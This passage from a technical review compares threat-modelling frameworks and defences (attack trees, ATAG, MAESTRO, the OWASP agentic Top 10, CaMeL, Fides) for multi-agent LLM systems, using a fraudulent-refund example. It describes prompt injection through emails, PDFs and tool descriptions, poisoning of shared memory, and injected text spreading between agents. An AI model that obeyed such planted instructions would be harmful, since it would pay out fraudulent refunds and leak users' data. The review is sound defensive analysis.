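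The method avoids the shared-memory error because it takes the lowest score, so counting a false entry twice changes nothing (the lower of 3.89 and 3.89 is still 3.89). But the score also does not reflect the value of a second control. A path that requires the attacker to fool two equally gullible agents scores the same as a path with one. In the table, using every control scores no better than using only the execution controls. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as useful because it discourages a team from adding controls that duplicate the same reduction. That is good advice only if the extra controls add nothing, which a lowest-score rule cannot establish.

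A rule for adjusting the complexity factor is harder to defend. If at least half of the preconditions are difficult to achieve, the method also treats the execution step as difficult. In one worked example, a control makes one of two alternative preconditions harder to achieve. The score for the execution step falls, even though the attacker can still use the easy alternative. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this way of resolving ties conservative, but it makes the system look safer.

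The method also fits the support system poorly in places. Every path to prompt injection in the tree starts with control of the channel that carries prompts, such as through a stolen password, an infected computer or a malicious user. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for more than a password, and approved devices therefore help to bring the prompt injection score down from 7.5 to 5.3. But neither would stop a stranger who emails the retailer, because the stranger doesn't need to log in or use an approved device. Integrity checks on shared context also lower the score in the table, but like signatures on messages, they would not detect that the orchestrator's note was false from the start.

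Without controls, 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees have the same overall score of 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to choosing attacks that work over a network and giving every goal one kind of severe harm. They advise readers to look at how controls change a score and where in the tree the difficulty lies. They did not attack a running system to test whether paths with lower scores are harder, so the scores rank the paths by analogy with other software.

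### ATAG's automatically generated graphs

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates the diagram automatically. It extends MulVAL, a tool that works out attack routes through computer networks from facts and rules. The facts describe which agents receive users' requests, which agents pass data to one another, which model each one runs on, and which protections are missing. The rules state what follows from those facts. For example, an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it receives user input, its model has a known weakness to such attacks, and nothing cleans the input. Other rules describe how the attack spreads to the next agent. The result is an attack graph, in which one node can lead to several others.

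The probabilities come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues compiled from three papers and their own attacks. It contains 44 records covering 37 model versions, and many records include an attack success rate. One gives 64% for an attack that plants a malicious file among the documents that a Llama 3 model searches. Such rates depend on the model version and on how hard the attacker tried, so a recorded rate can be far too low for a determined attacker, as the tuned memory attacks by Yang and colleagues showed.

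To score a path, ATAG multiplies the scores of everything a step requires and takes the highest score where there are alternatives. This repeats the shared-node error, even though the graph draws the shared node only once. In one of the test applications, the last agent can leak data only if an attacker can inject a prompt into the orchestrator, another agent misclassifies an email, and the last agent has already leaked its own instructions. The misclassification and the leaked instructions also depend on that injection. Applying the published rules back to the start of the path multiplies the injection's probability into the final score four times. If that probability were 0.5, it would contribute a factor of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, instead of the correct 0.5.

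ATAG can record whether two agents communicate through short-term memory, long-term memory or a direct message, but its published rules don't use this detail. A note that stays in a store for months therefore has the same effect on the graph as a message read once. ATAG also estimates the potential impact of compromising an agent from its number of interactions. In the support system, this would rate the orchestrator's impact higher than the refund agent's, because the orchestrator exchanges messages with four agents and the refund agent with one, even though only the refund agent can pay out money.

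Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications whose agents all ran on GPT-4o mini. The first, a trip planner, has three agents in a chain. The attacker inserted a recommendation for a malicious website into the travel request, the research agent read hidden text on the site, and the final itinerary sent the traveller to a place the attacker had chosen. The second answers email and has an orchestrator and four specialised agents. One hostile email got it to reveal an agent's system prompt, and another got it to search the inbox for confidential messages and send the attacker their senders, subject lines and opening words.

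The graphs contained every step of these attacks, which Gandhi and colleagues count as validation. This shows that the notation can describe a real attack that passes through several agents, but it is weak evidence that ATAG can predict anything, because they had written the rules with these attack scenarios in mind. They also did not compare the path scores with how often the attacks worked. A more demanding test would fix the rules in advance, generate a graph for an unfamiliar application, and then have a separate team attack that application.

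### Loops between agents

The support system contains a loop, because the orchestrator can retrieve a false rule and save new notes based on it. But Mauw and Oostdijk do not allow cycles in an attack tree. If a team only wants to know whether an attack is possible, it can cut the loop without changing the answer, because an attacker who already has a false note in the store gains no new ability from a copy. The loop does affect how long the attack lasts and how likely it is to succeed, since each copy gives agents another chance to retrieve the false rule.

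Neither method deals with this. Nagaraja and Bahsi include endless loops between agents in their trees only as an attack that uses up computing power, and they acknowledge that CVSS cannot properly represent them. The rules published with ATAG all lead forward from one kind of weakness to the next. Its procedure for finding paths does not check for steps it has already visited, so it would extend the same path forever on a graph with a cycle.

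A separate calculation can cover the loop. Let m be the average number of new false notes that one false note produces before someone removes it. If m is less than 1, one planted note leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) notes in total, or two when m = 0.5. If m is greater than 1, the number tends to keep growing.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) extends this to different kinds of agent. In an invented example, each compromised networked agent goes on to compromise an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent goes on to compromise an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. The attack would die out within either group alone, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. When the groups are connected, they keep reinfecting each other, and the overall growth factor (the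 largest eigenvalue of the table of rates) is 1.092. Controls that cut all four rates reduce it to 0.381. Matsuoka stresses that none of these figures was measured. The example shows that testing each group separately can miss a loop that runs through both.

### The case for leaving the numbers out

Matsuoka also analyses attacks without using probabilities. In one scenario, a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents, perhaps in shared memory, until a trigger makes them all destroy data. He writes the attack as AND and OR conditions and insists that these are "not probability products". Experiments have demonstrated each step separately, in different systems and under different conditions. In his view, this shows that each step is feasible, but not that the whole attack has happened or that the measured rates would stay the same when the steps are combined. He found no public record of the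 complete attack up to 5 August 2026.

From these conditions he derives the smallest sets of events that a defender has to prevent. Every route requires the same six events, including the agent having the authority to act and recovery failing, so preventing any one of them is enough. A defender who cannot be sure of preventing one has to block all the routes by which the attack reaches many agents. Blocking only the triggers that an attacker broadcasts to all the agents at once is not enough, because compromised agents could still pass the attack to one another.

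The same reasoning works on the refund tree. Four sets of steps suffice for the fraud:

- a hidden instruction alters the summary, the reviewer approves, and the refund agent pays
- an email lies, the reviewer approves, and the refund agent pays
- the orchestrator saves a false rule and skips the reviewer, and the refund agent pays
- the orchestrator saves a false rule, the reviewer accepts it, and the refund agent pays

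All four sets end with the refund agent paying, so a control at that point affects all of them. Keeping false rules out of the store blocks only the last two. Securing the reviewer blocks the sets in which it makes a decision, but the orchestrator could still skip the reviewer. The team can work this out without any probabilities, and the analysis stays valid when the retailer changes models, as long as the connections between the agents stay the same.

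Numbers are still useful for deciding what to do first. The four sets look equally important when listed, but a plain lie takes almost no effort, while a working false rule may take weeks. Rough estimates of effort, or labels such as "any customer could do this", may be enough to rank them. A probability for the whole tree is harder to justify because it depends on how the failures are related, which testing agents one at a time does not show. If the retailer knows only that the reviewer and the refund agent each fail in 10% of cases, both could fail in anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases. To narrow the range, the retailer would have to put a false entry in a copy of the store, run the same cases through both agents, and count how often they fail together.

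## Which layer do published frameworks assign each threat to?

An attack tree contains only the attacks that the team building it thinks of. Published frameworks give a team ready-made lists of threats, often grouped into layers. A layer is a group of components that the framework treats as one place for threats and controls. The grouping affects where a team looks for a control. If the retailer files the false refund rule under memory, it will probably check what agents write to the store. If it files the rule under coordination between agents, it may look at the orchestrator's messages instead.

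Three threats to the support system make the frameworks easier to compare:

- The store contains a false rule that broken kettles qualify for a refund without review.
- The refund agent receives a request for an undeserved payment. An attacker may have forged it, or the orchestrator may have written it after a customer lied.
- The supplier of the payment tool adds a line to the tool's description saying that refunds under €100 need no approval.

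A tool description is text describing what a tool does and when to use it. The software puts this text in the model's context window, so it can carry instructions, as an email can. Many agents now load descriptions from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Chu notes that the agent reads these descriptions before the user's first message. He cites an unreviewed study of hundreds of open-source MCP servers that found malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 5% of the servers.

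### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in February 2025. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that older methods such as STRIDE don't explicitly consider how agents affect one another. This criticism is fair, although STRIDE's tampering category covers the false refund rule.

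MAESTRO has seven layers. The middle column below fits them to the support system.

| Layer | In the support system | Some of the threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language models behind the agents | Hidden triggers, poisoned training data |
| 2. Data operations | The memory store and its search program | Altered data, compromised retrieval |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs each agent's loop | Malicious libraries, weak input checks |
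| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | Malicious software images, overload |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | Falsified monitoring data, leaks through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | The reviewer, if the retailer counts it as a security agent | Evasion or takeover of security agents |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agents' dealings with customers and outside services | Impersonation, misuse of tools, altered goals |

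Layer 6 applies across the other layers. Huang also lists threats that span layers, such as supply chain attacks and the spread of an altered goal from one agent to another. In his example, an attacker breaks into a server at layer 4 and plants data in the agent's store at layer 2. The next update then trains the model on that data, which corrupts the model at layer 1.

To use MAESTRO, a team divides its system into the seven layers, reviews the listed threats for each, and looks for attacks that cross layers. It then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans and implements controls, and keeps monitoring.

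The layer 2 list is the most useful for the kettle email. "Data tampering" fits the false rule because its definition includes changes to stored data. "Data poisoning" fits less well, despite sounding closer, because Huang defines it as manipulating training data and the retailer doesn't train a model.

The search for attacks that cross layers is harder. The rule sits in layer 2, and the refund agent misuses its payment tool in layer 7. The nearest entry on the cross-layer list is the spread of an altered goal, but nobody has altered the refund agent's goal. It still tries to pay the refunds the retailer owes, but it is mistaken about which ones those are.

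The seven layer lists also leave out prompt injection and interception of messages between agents, so a team building a multi-agent system could overlook both if it read only those lists. Huang discusses them in a separate set of architecture patterns, with prompt injection under conversational agents and message interception under the multi-agent pattern.

### OWASP's guide and Top 10

OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, has adopted MAESTRO for its work on agents. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) applies the foundation's general list of agent threats to real multi-agent systems.

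Agentic Threat Modeling, an independent playbook that builds on the guide, shows how hard it is to give each threat one layer. It lists corrupted messages between agents in two rows, one on memory manipulation and one on communication. It assigns the memory manipulation row to data operations and the cross-layer category, and the communication row to agent frameworks, the agent ecosystem and the cross-layer category.

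The playbook also matches threats to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. It puts memory poisoning and corrupted messages under the same entry, which covers failure to verify that data is authentic. This fits the support system, because a false refund rule can mislead the refund agent whether it arrives in a note or a message.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications has no layers. It ranks ten risks, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, explains each one. Four of them bear directly on shared memory, messages and tools:

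- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, covers tools, prompts, models and outside agents that someone has poisoned or impersonated.
- ASI06, memory and context poisoning, covers false content in a memory store or a context window. In the example, an attacker gets text into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which goes on giving wrong answers weeks later.
- ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, covers messages that an attacker can fake, change or replay. In the example, an attacker copies the descriptor of a genuine agent and registers an impostor, and the other agents start sending it their messages.
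- ASI08, cascading failures, covers one error that spreads through several agents. In the example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, the other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down parts of the network.

The last example doesn't need an attacker, because the detection agent could simply have made a mistake.

One fraud can fall under several of these codes, because some describe how the attacker gets in and others describe what happens afterwards. The kettle email might count as ASI01 (agent goal hijack) if it contains a hidden instruction, as ASI06 once the false rule is in the store, and as ASI08 when the other agents act on it. If a clerk approves the payment because the reviewer said it was in order, ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation) also applies. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI09 with almost the same case, in which a poisoned memory entry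 leads an assistant to declare a supplier payment safe and a finance employee approves it.

Names and numbers also vary between documents. A table in the slides marked "Release Candidate" calls ASI06 "Memory & Context Injection", while a later slide calls it "Memory & Context Poisoning". Agentic Threat Modeling uses the code ASI06 for supply chain attacks. Writing the name of the risk next to its code is therefore safer. OWASP lists a second version of another guide, *Securing Agentic Applications*, for November 2026, so some of this advice may soon change.

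### The Layered Attack Surface Model

Chu's model also has seven layers, but it divides the system by what each part takes on trust.

| Layer | What it takes on trust | In the support system |
|---|---|---|
| L1. Foundation | The model's training | The behaviour of the models the retailer rents |
| L2. Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | The orchestrator's plan for a case |
| L3. Memory | Whatever a search returns | Notes about refunds |
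| L4. Tool execution | Whatever a tool returns | Emails, web pages and payment confirmations |
| L5. Coordination | Messages from other agents, according to their role | The intake agent's summary |
| L6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | The payment tool and its description |
| L7. Governance | The logs | The record that links a payment to an email |

Under Chu's rule, two attack surfaces belong to different layers only if each has its own trust boundary and the controls that work at one do not apply at the other. L1 and L2 are therefore separate, even though both depend on the same model. Safer training acts on the model, while a check on the orchestrator's plan can catch a false assumption in a particular case. Chu goes further and claims that a control working purely at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

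His own worked system, HelpDesk-Agent, is close to the retailer's. He follows a fraud through it:

1. A customer sends a support ticket with a receipt attached as a PDF. Tiny text in the PDF tells the agent to remember that it should approve one user's refunds above $500 without verification.
2. The agent treats the instruction as a fact and saves it in long-term memory (L3).
3. Six weeks later, the agent retrieves the note while handling another ticket and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.
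4. When the agent escalates to a separate billing agent, it passes on the contaminated summary, which the billing agent accepts as authenticated context (L5).

Chu gives two versions of how the text got in. In his discussion of tools, it arrives in the notes field of the refund tool, in a remark from an outside billing system. Both versions start at L4 in his scheme, because the agent treats outside text as a reliable result. L7 is also involved, because someone has to explain afterwards why the money went out.

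The layer therefore depends on which step the team has in mind, and it can also depend on a tie-breaking rule. When a paper's layer was unclear, Chu chose the lower-numbered one. His survey assigned papers to the memory layer 25 times and to the coordination layer 15 times. The rule may have widened this gap, because an attack on a shared store could reasonably go in either layer.

### The three threats side by side

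| Threat | MAESTRO | OWASP Top 10 | Layered Attack Surface Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rule in the store | Layer 2, data operations | ASI06, memory and context poisoning | L3, with a link to L5 when agents share the store |
| Forged payment request | Layer 7 if the attacker impersonates an agent, layer 2 if he alters a message on its way | ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | L5, coordination |
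| Payment request based on a lie | No close match | ASI07, or ASI01 if a hidden instruction caused it | L5, coordination |
| Malicious tool description | No entry of its own; the closest are supply chain attacks in layer 3 and inaccurate descriptions of agents in layer 7 | ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | L6, and in some cases L4 |

The frameworks nearly agree about the false rule because the attack, the component and the most obvious control are all in the store. The rule is saved there, and a check on what agents write could keep it out. Chu also links the threat to L5 because one agent's note can mislead the others.

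The frameworks differ more on messages. MAESTRO's entries cover an attacker who changes a message or impersonates another agent, but not a customer's lie that the intake agent reports accurately. Sotiropoulos includes a lack of "semantic validation" in ASI07, meaning that nobody checks a message's content in addition to its sender. Coordination in Chu's model also covers the lie, because the weakness is that agents believe a message based on the sender's role.

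A malicious tool description is hard to assign to one layer because the supplier writes it long before it does any harm. Chu assigns it to L6 because the retailer could inspect it before installing the tool, but also discusses it under L4 because the damage occurs when the agent uses its tools.

Prompt injection through an email causes a similar disagreement. Agentic Threat Modeling recommends assigning prompt injection to MAESTRO's layer 1 when a user types the instructions in directly, and to layer 3 when they arrive through tools and workflows. Chu puts the email under L4, because that is where software could mark the text as untrusted before the model reads it.

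These differences arise because the frameworks sort threats by different criteria. MAESTRO mostly sorts them by the component under attack, although its layer 7 includes outcomes such as tool misuse. The Top 10 sorts some by how the attacker gets in and others by the kind of harm. The Layered Attack Surface Model sorts them by the trust that the attacker exploits, and therefore by where a control could act.

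Chu argues that his way of sorting threats prevents mistakes, citing two real incidents. In the first, a compromised MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. In the second, text in project files could make the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run an attacker's commands. He says OWASP's older Top 10 for language model applications labels both as LLM07, insecure plugin design. But verifying components before installation would address the first incident, while isolating the tool's output would address the second.

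The comparison is a little unfair to OWASP, because its 2025 edition no longer contains that category. LLM07 is system prompt leakage in the slides by Sotiropoulos. The general point still holds, because two attacks with the same name can need different controls.

A retailer can avoid much of the confusion by recording where each threat enters, where its harm appears, and where a control could act, instead of assigning the threat to one layer. The false refund rule enters through an email and does its harm when the refund agent pays. The retailer could stop it at a third place, the program that writes to the memory store.

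### MITRE ATLAS and NIST

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It has no layers either, so it is more useful for describing an attacker's steps than for deciding which component should stop them.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) rates ATLAS best of 16 frameworks on attacks that exploit trust between agents. It also criticizes a US Defense Department guide that takes its threats from ATLAS, arguing that the guide's taxonomy reflects older attacks on machine learning and does not model newer attacks on language model agents. These two assessments are hard to reconcile unless the guide used only part of ATLAS or an early version.

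NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists direct and indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and supply chain weaknesses. The false refund rule could go under data poisoning and the malicious tool description under the supply chain. Nguyen and colleagues find no controls in the profile for checking the integrity of memory or verifying chains of trust between agents. The profile covers identifying such risks and deciding who is responsible for them, but not the engineering needed to address them. NIST has since asked the public for information on agent security, and the 16-framework comparison was a response to that request.

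### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

The comparison measures how much of a list of threats each framework addresses. Nguyen and colleagues compiled a description of multi-agent systems that ran to thousands of pages, then used a generative model to identify threats to each part. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories.

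Each framework received a score for each threat. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and a 3 means a direct and specific way to reduce the threat. A framework's "coverage" is the share of threats on which it scored 2 or 3.

| Framework | Coverage | Share of threats scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic security work | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
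| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model for agents from Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| GAO accountability framework for US federal agencies | 40.9% | 0% |

OWASP has a small lead in coverage and a much larger one in direct and specific advice, though it scored a 3 on only 28 of the 193 threats. A score of 2 can mean little. The 2021 GAO framework, for example, counts as covering 79 of the threats even though, according to Nguyen and colleagues, it contains no specific technical controls.

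The abstract says that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which seems to contradict the 65.3%. The two could both be true if OWASP did well overall without doing well in any category, but simple arithmetic rules this out. Let c be a framework's coverage and s the share of threats scoring 3. Every threat scores at least 1, those in c add 1 more, and those in s add another, so the average score is

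m = 1 + c + s

For OWASP this gives 1 + 0.653 + 0.145 = 1.798, which matches the published average. Since s cannot exceed c, coverage c must be at least (m − 1)/2, where m is the average score. OWASP averaged 2.12 on memory poisoning and 2.16 on identity and provenance. It therefore covered at least 56% of the first category's threats and 58% of the second's, so the abstract's statement is wrong as worded.

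The abstract was probably meant to make a different claim, which appears in a chart caption in the paper. According to the caption, no category reaches an average of 1.6 across all 16 frameworks, the level at which a majority of frameworks would provide meaningful coverage. The averages are all below 1.6, with memory poisoning highest at 1.578. But we can't tell from an average how most frameworks score, and by the same formula, up to 57.8% of the scores for memory poisoning could be 2 or higher.

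The category averages may be more useful to the retailer than the overall ranking. Memory poisoning has the best coverage of the nine categories. Trust exploitation, which includes attacks that spread from agent to agent, averages only 1.369. Data leakage, at 1.340, and unpredictable model behaviour, at 1.231, have the lowest averages. These three categories have 34 threats each, more than half of the list in total, while memory poisoning has 16 and injection has 7. The overall percentages would change if the list were divided differently.

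The ranking warrants caution for other reasons too. The prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed in kind from the risks of a single model, and models usually produce such an explanation when asked. The published catalogue still includes familiar problems, such as misconfigured servers. Nguyen and colleagues describe the threats as plausible routes of attack rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

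OWASP's figure is also for a set of five documents, including the Top 10 and work based on MAESTRO, so a team that reads only the Top 10 should expect less coverage. The scores measure what the documents address, and nobody attacked a system to test whether following the advice would protect it.

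## Which component should hold each control?

The retailer may use a framework to classify a false refund rule as a memory threat, but it still has to decide whether the orchestrator, the database or some other program should reject the rule. Two works from the 1970s help with that decision.

James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. The monitor must be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to analyse and test completely. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers. One, complete mediation, requires a check on every access and discourages relying on the remembered result of an earlier check. Another, least privilege, gives each program only the access its job requires.

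### A rule for placing controls

For agents, these principles suggest three questions about each threat:

- Which component can see the evidence of the attack?
- Which component can stop the effect, whatever route the attack takes?
- Which component can the attacker not steer?

The control belongs in a component that meets all three conditions. The condition on evidence has become harder to meet since the 1970s. An operating system deciding whether to open a file already has the user's identity and the list of permissions, but nothing in a payment request shows that it began as a sentence in a stranger's email.

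If no component qualifies, the designer can give the evidence to one that can act, for example by having software attach a list of source emails to a note. The designer can also cap the damage, or change the procedure to produce better evidence, such as by asking the customer to send back the kettle.

Least privilege is necessary but not sufficient here. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies an agent's use of a resource. The refund agent's job is to pay refunds, so the gate has to allow it to pay. The paper recommends adding integrity and confidentiality labels on top of access control.

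### Why the reviewer agent cannot hold the control

The reviewer agent reads the customer's story and the notes on the case, so it has more of the evidence than any ordinary program. But the orchestrator can skip it, and an attacker can steer its decision through the wording of an email. A more resistant model makes steering harder but doesn't rule it out, especially if the attacker can try many times. The reviewer also fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small and testable, because no one can inspect billions of parameters and establish how the model will respond to every possible email.

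An attacker may influence the requested amount, but a program that compares it with the price in the sales records will not approve €400 for a €40 kettle, however the request is worded. The program may have bugs, but at a few dozen lines it is short enough to review.

Jing and colleagues survey several defences that give one agent a dedicated safety role, such as inspecting the others' output. An inspecting agent helps only as far as it can resist malicious instructions in the text it inspects. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the support system, one email can influence all five agents, so ordinary software has to enforce the firm limits.

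### Controls for the support system

The table applies the rule to the support system after the earlier repair, which stopped the intake and research agents from writing to the store. "Agent software" means the ordinary code that fills context windows, passes messages and runs tools.

| Threat | Component that can see it | Component that can stop it | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
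| Memory write: the orchestrator saves a false refund rule | The agent software, which knows what emails the orchestrator's text came from | The program that writes to the store | Agents save only case notes, each with its source emails; policy notes come only from the retailer's documents | The false claim survives as a case note |
| Retrieval: a stranger's old note influences a new case | The search program, if entries carry their sources | The search program | Policy searches return only policy notes; case searches return only that customer's notes and approved product notes | A customer's own earlier lies come back |
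| Message: a summary carries an injected instruction or a lie | The agent software, for the origin of the text but not its truth | The agent software | Fixed fields for the order number and reason; any other text goes only to a model without tools | The customer gives a false reason |
| Tool call: an agent attempts something its case does not need | The agent software | The agent software | Credentials that work for one case and one kind of action | An agent takes a permitted action for a bad reason |
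| Tool description: the supplier adds a line waiving approval | The agent software, which can compare the text with the approved version | The agent software | Refuse a changed description until a person approves it | The person misses the line |
| Payment: the refund agent requests an undeserved refund | The payment program, for conflicts with the sales records; no component, for the state of the kettle | The payment program | Check the order, amount, card, earlier refunds and reviewer's approval; require the item back above a set price | The customer sends back a different, broken kettle |
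| Reply: the text includes another customer's address | The agent software, if notes carry confidentiality labels | The program that sends replies | Block text derived from other customers' notes | The reply reveals something indirectly |

The payment control works only if the refund agent gives up its key to the payment service, because while the agent's own software holds the key, it can make a payment without passing the check. The reviewer's approval should also name the order and the amount. Otherwise an approval for a €40 refund could be used to release €400. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this danger of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check.

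*AgentKernel* goes further on retrieval by keeping each agent's memory private by default. Sharing an entry requires a list of permitted agents, a workspace for one task, or a person's approval. For replies, *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives each outgoing channel its own label, so software can keep internal text out of a public chat.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

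Much of the work on enforcing limits outside the model starts from the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads only trusted instructions and plans the tool calls, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), turns the plan into a program. The privileged model writes Python code before any outside data arrives. For a refund, the code might look like this:

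```
claim  = quarantined_model(email, fields=["order_number", "reason"])
order  = sales_records(claim.order_number)
advice = quarantined_model([order, claim], answer=["approve", "refuse"])
if advice == "approve":
    pay(order.number, order.price, order.card)
```

A special interpreter runs the code and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a policy, such as "the card must come from the sales records". CaMeL's term for the records is capabilities, but they are not the access tokens that Hardy recommended.

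*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a new one. In the refund code, a hidden instruction in the email could turn "refuse" into "approve", but it could not send the money to a different card or trigger a second payment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly says that an injection cannot add a call, but it can still make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

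The guarantee assumes that the user is honest and the tools do what they claim. The first assumption fails if the retailer treats the customer as the user, because the privileged model would then read the hostile email as its instruction. So the retailer has to supply the instruction itself ("process this email under the refund procedure") and pass the email in as data. Protection against misuse of the data also depends on the tools' policies, and Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that each one has to be correct and complete.

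On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions, CaMeL was substantially more secure than marking untrusted text, restating the task after it, or filtering the available tools, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. They call the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. The loss was total in Zhang and Lu's tests, where agents often needed instructions from outside sources. Even on ordinary tasks, the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen, so developers must document the exact format of every tool's output in advance.

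### CaMeL in a system of several agents

Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but a database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

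The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans, since neither planner saw the entry. But the orchestrator's code inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction. The notification agent's planner read the injected text and added an email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if agents can use any of their tools and pass the results on, any system of two or more agents with one untrusted tool will break control-flow integrity for some user request.

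The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named values, which it can use but not read. The orchestrator in the support system might send "pay the refund described in the attached values", with the order number and amount as values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the separation does not rely on the sending model to enforce it. Values keep their provenance as they pass from agent to agent.

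The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks for each model and setting. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
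| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from running CaMeL in each agent. The few attacks that still succeeded all did so through boundary laundering. Their small number may understate the danger, because the injected goals came from a benchmark for single agents and nobody had tuned them to exploit messages between agents. The tests also used no security policies, so they don't show whether multi-CaMeL would stop an attacker who changes a value, such as the payee, within a permitted plan.

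Peters-Gill and colleagues measured usefulness on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL's proofs and tests cover a tree of agents in which each parent calls its children, and the retailer's store is outside that tree. If the interpreter treated searches of the store as tool calls, retrieved notes could not enter an instruction, so neither the false refund rule nor a genuine rule could steer a planner. Any record of a note's origin would also be lost unless the store kept it.

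### Fides: checking labels before each action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* introduced Fides, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. Every piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either was untrusted, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the data that led to it is trusted, and a message may go out only if all its recipients may read its contents.

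To limit label creep, Fides stores an untrusted result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask a quarantined model a question about the contents and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The label also records this form, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text, since one bit can hardly carry an instruction.

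For refunds, though, one bit is often enough to determine the decision. If the planner asks whether the kettle arrived broken, a false "yes" can get the customer a refund.

Fides's formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that the agent copies directly to somewhere an attacker can read it, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Fides assumes that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are correct.

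In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks turned off, and none with them on. (The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected them after inspection.) The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A retailer labelling its own data would not know in advance which fields attacks would use.

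The next table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Protection reduced the average completion rate across the four settings from about 84% to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the loss is unavoidable under these policies, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

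### Carrying labels into memory

Fides does not keep its labels between runs, so *MemLineage* suggests using the two systems together, with Fides controlling planning and MemLineage keeping provenance.

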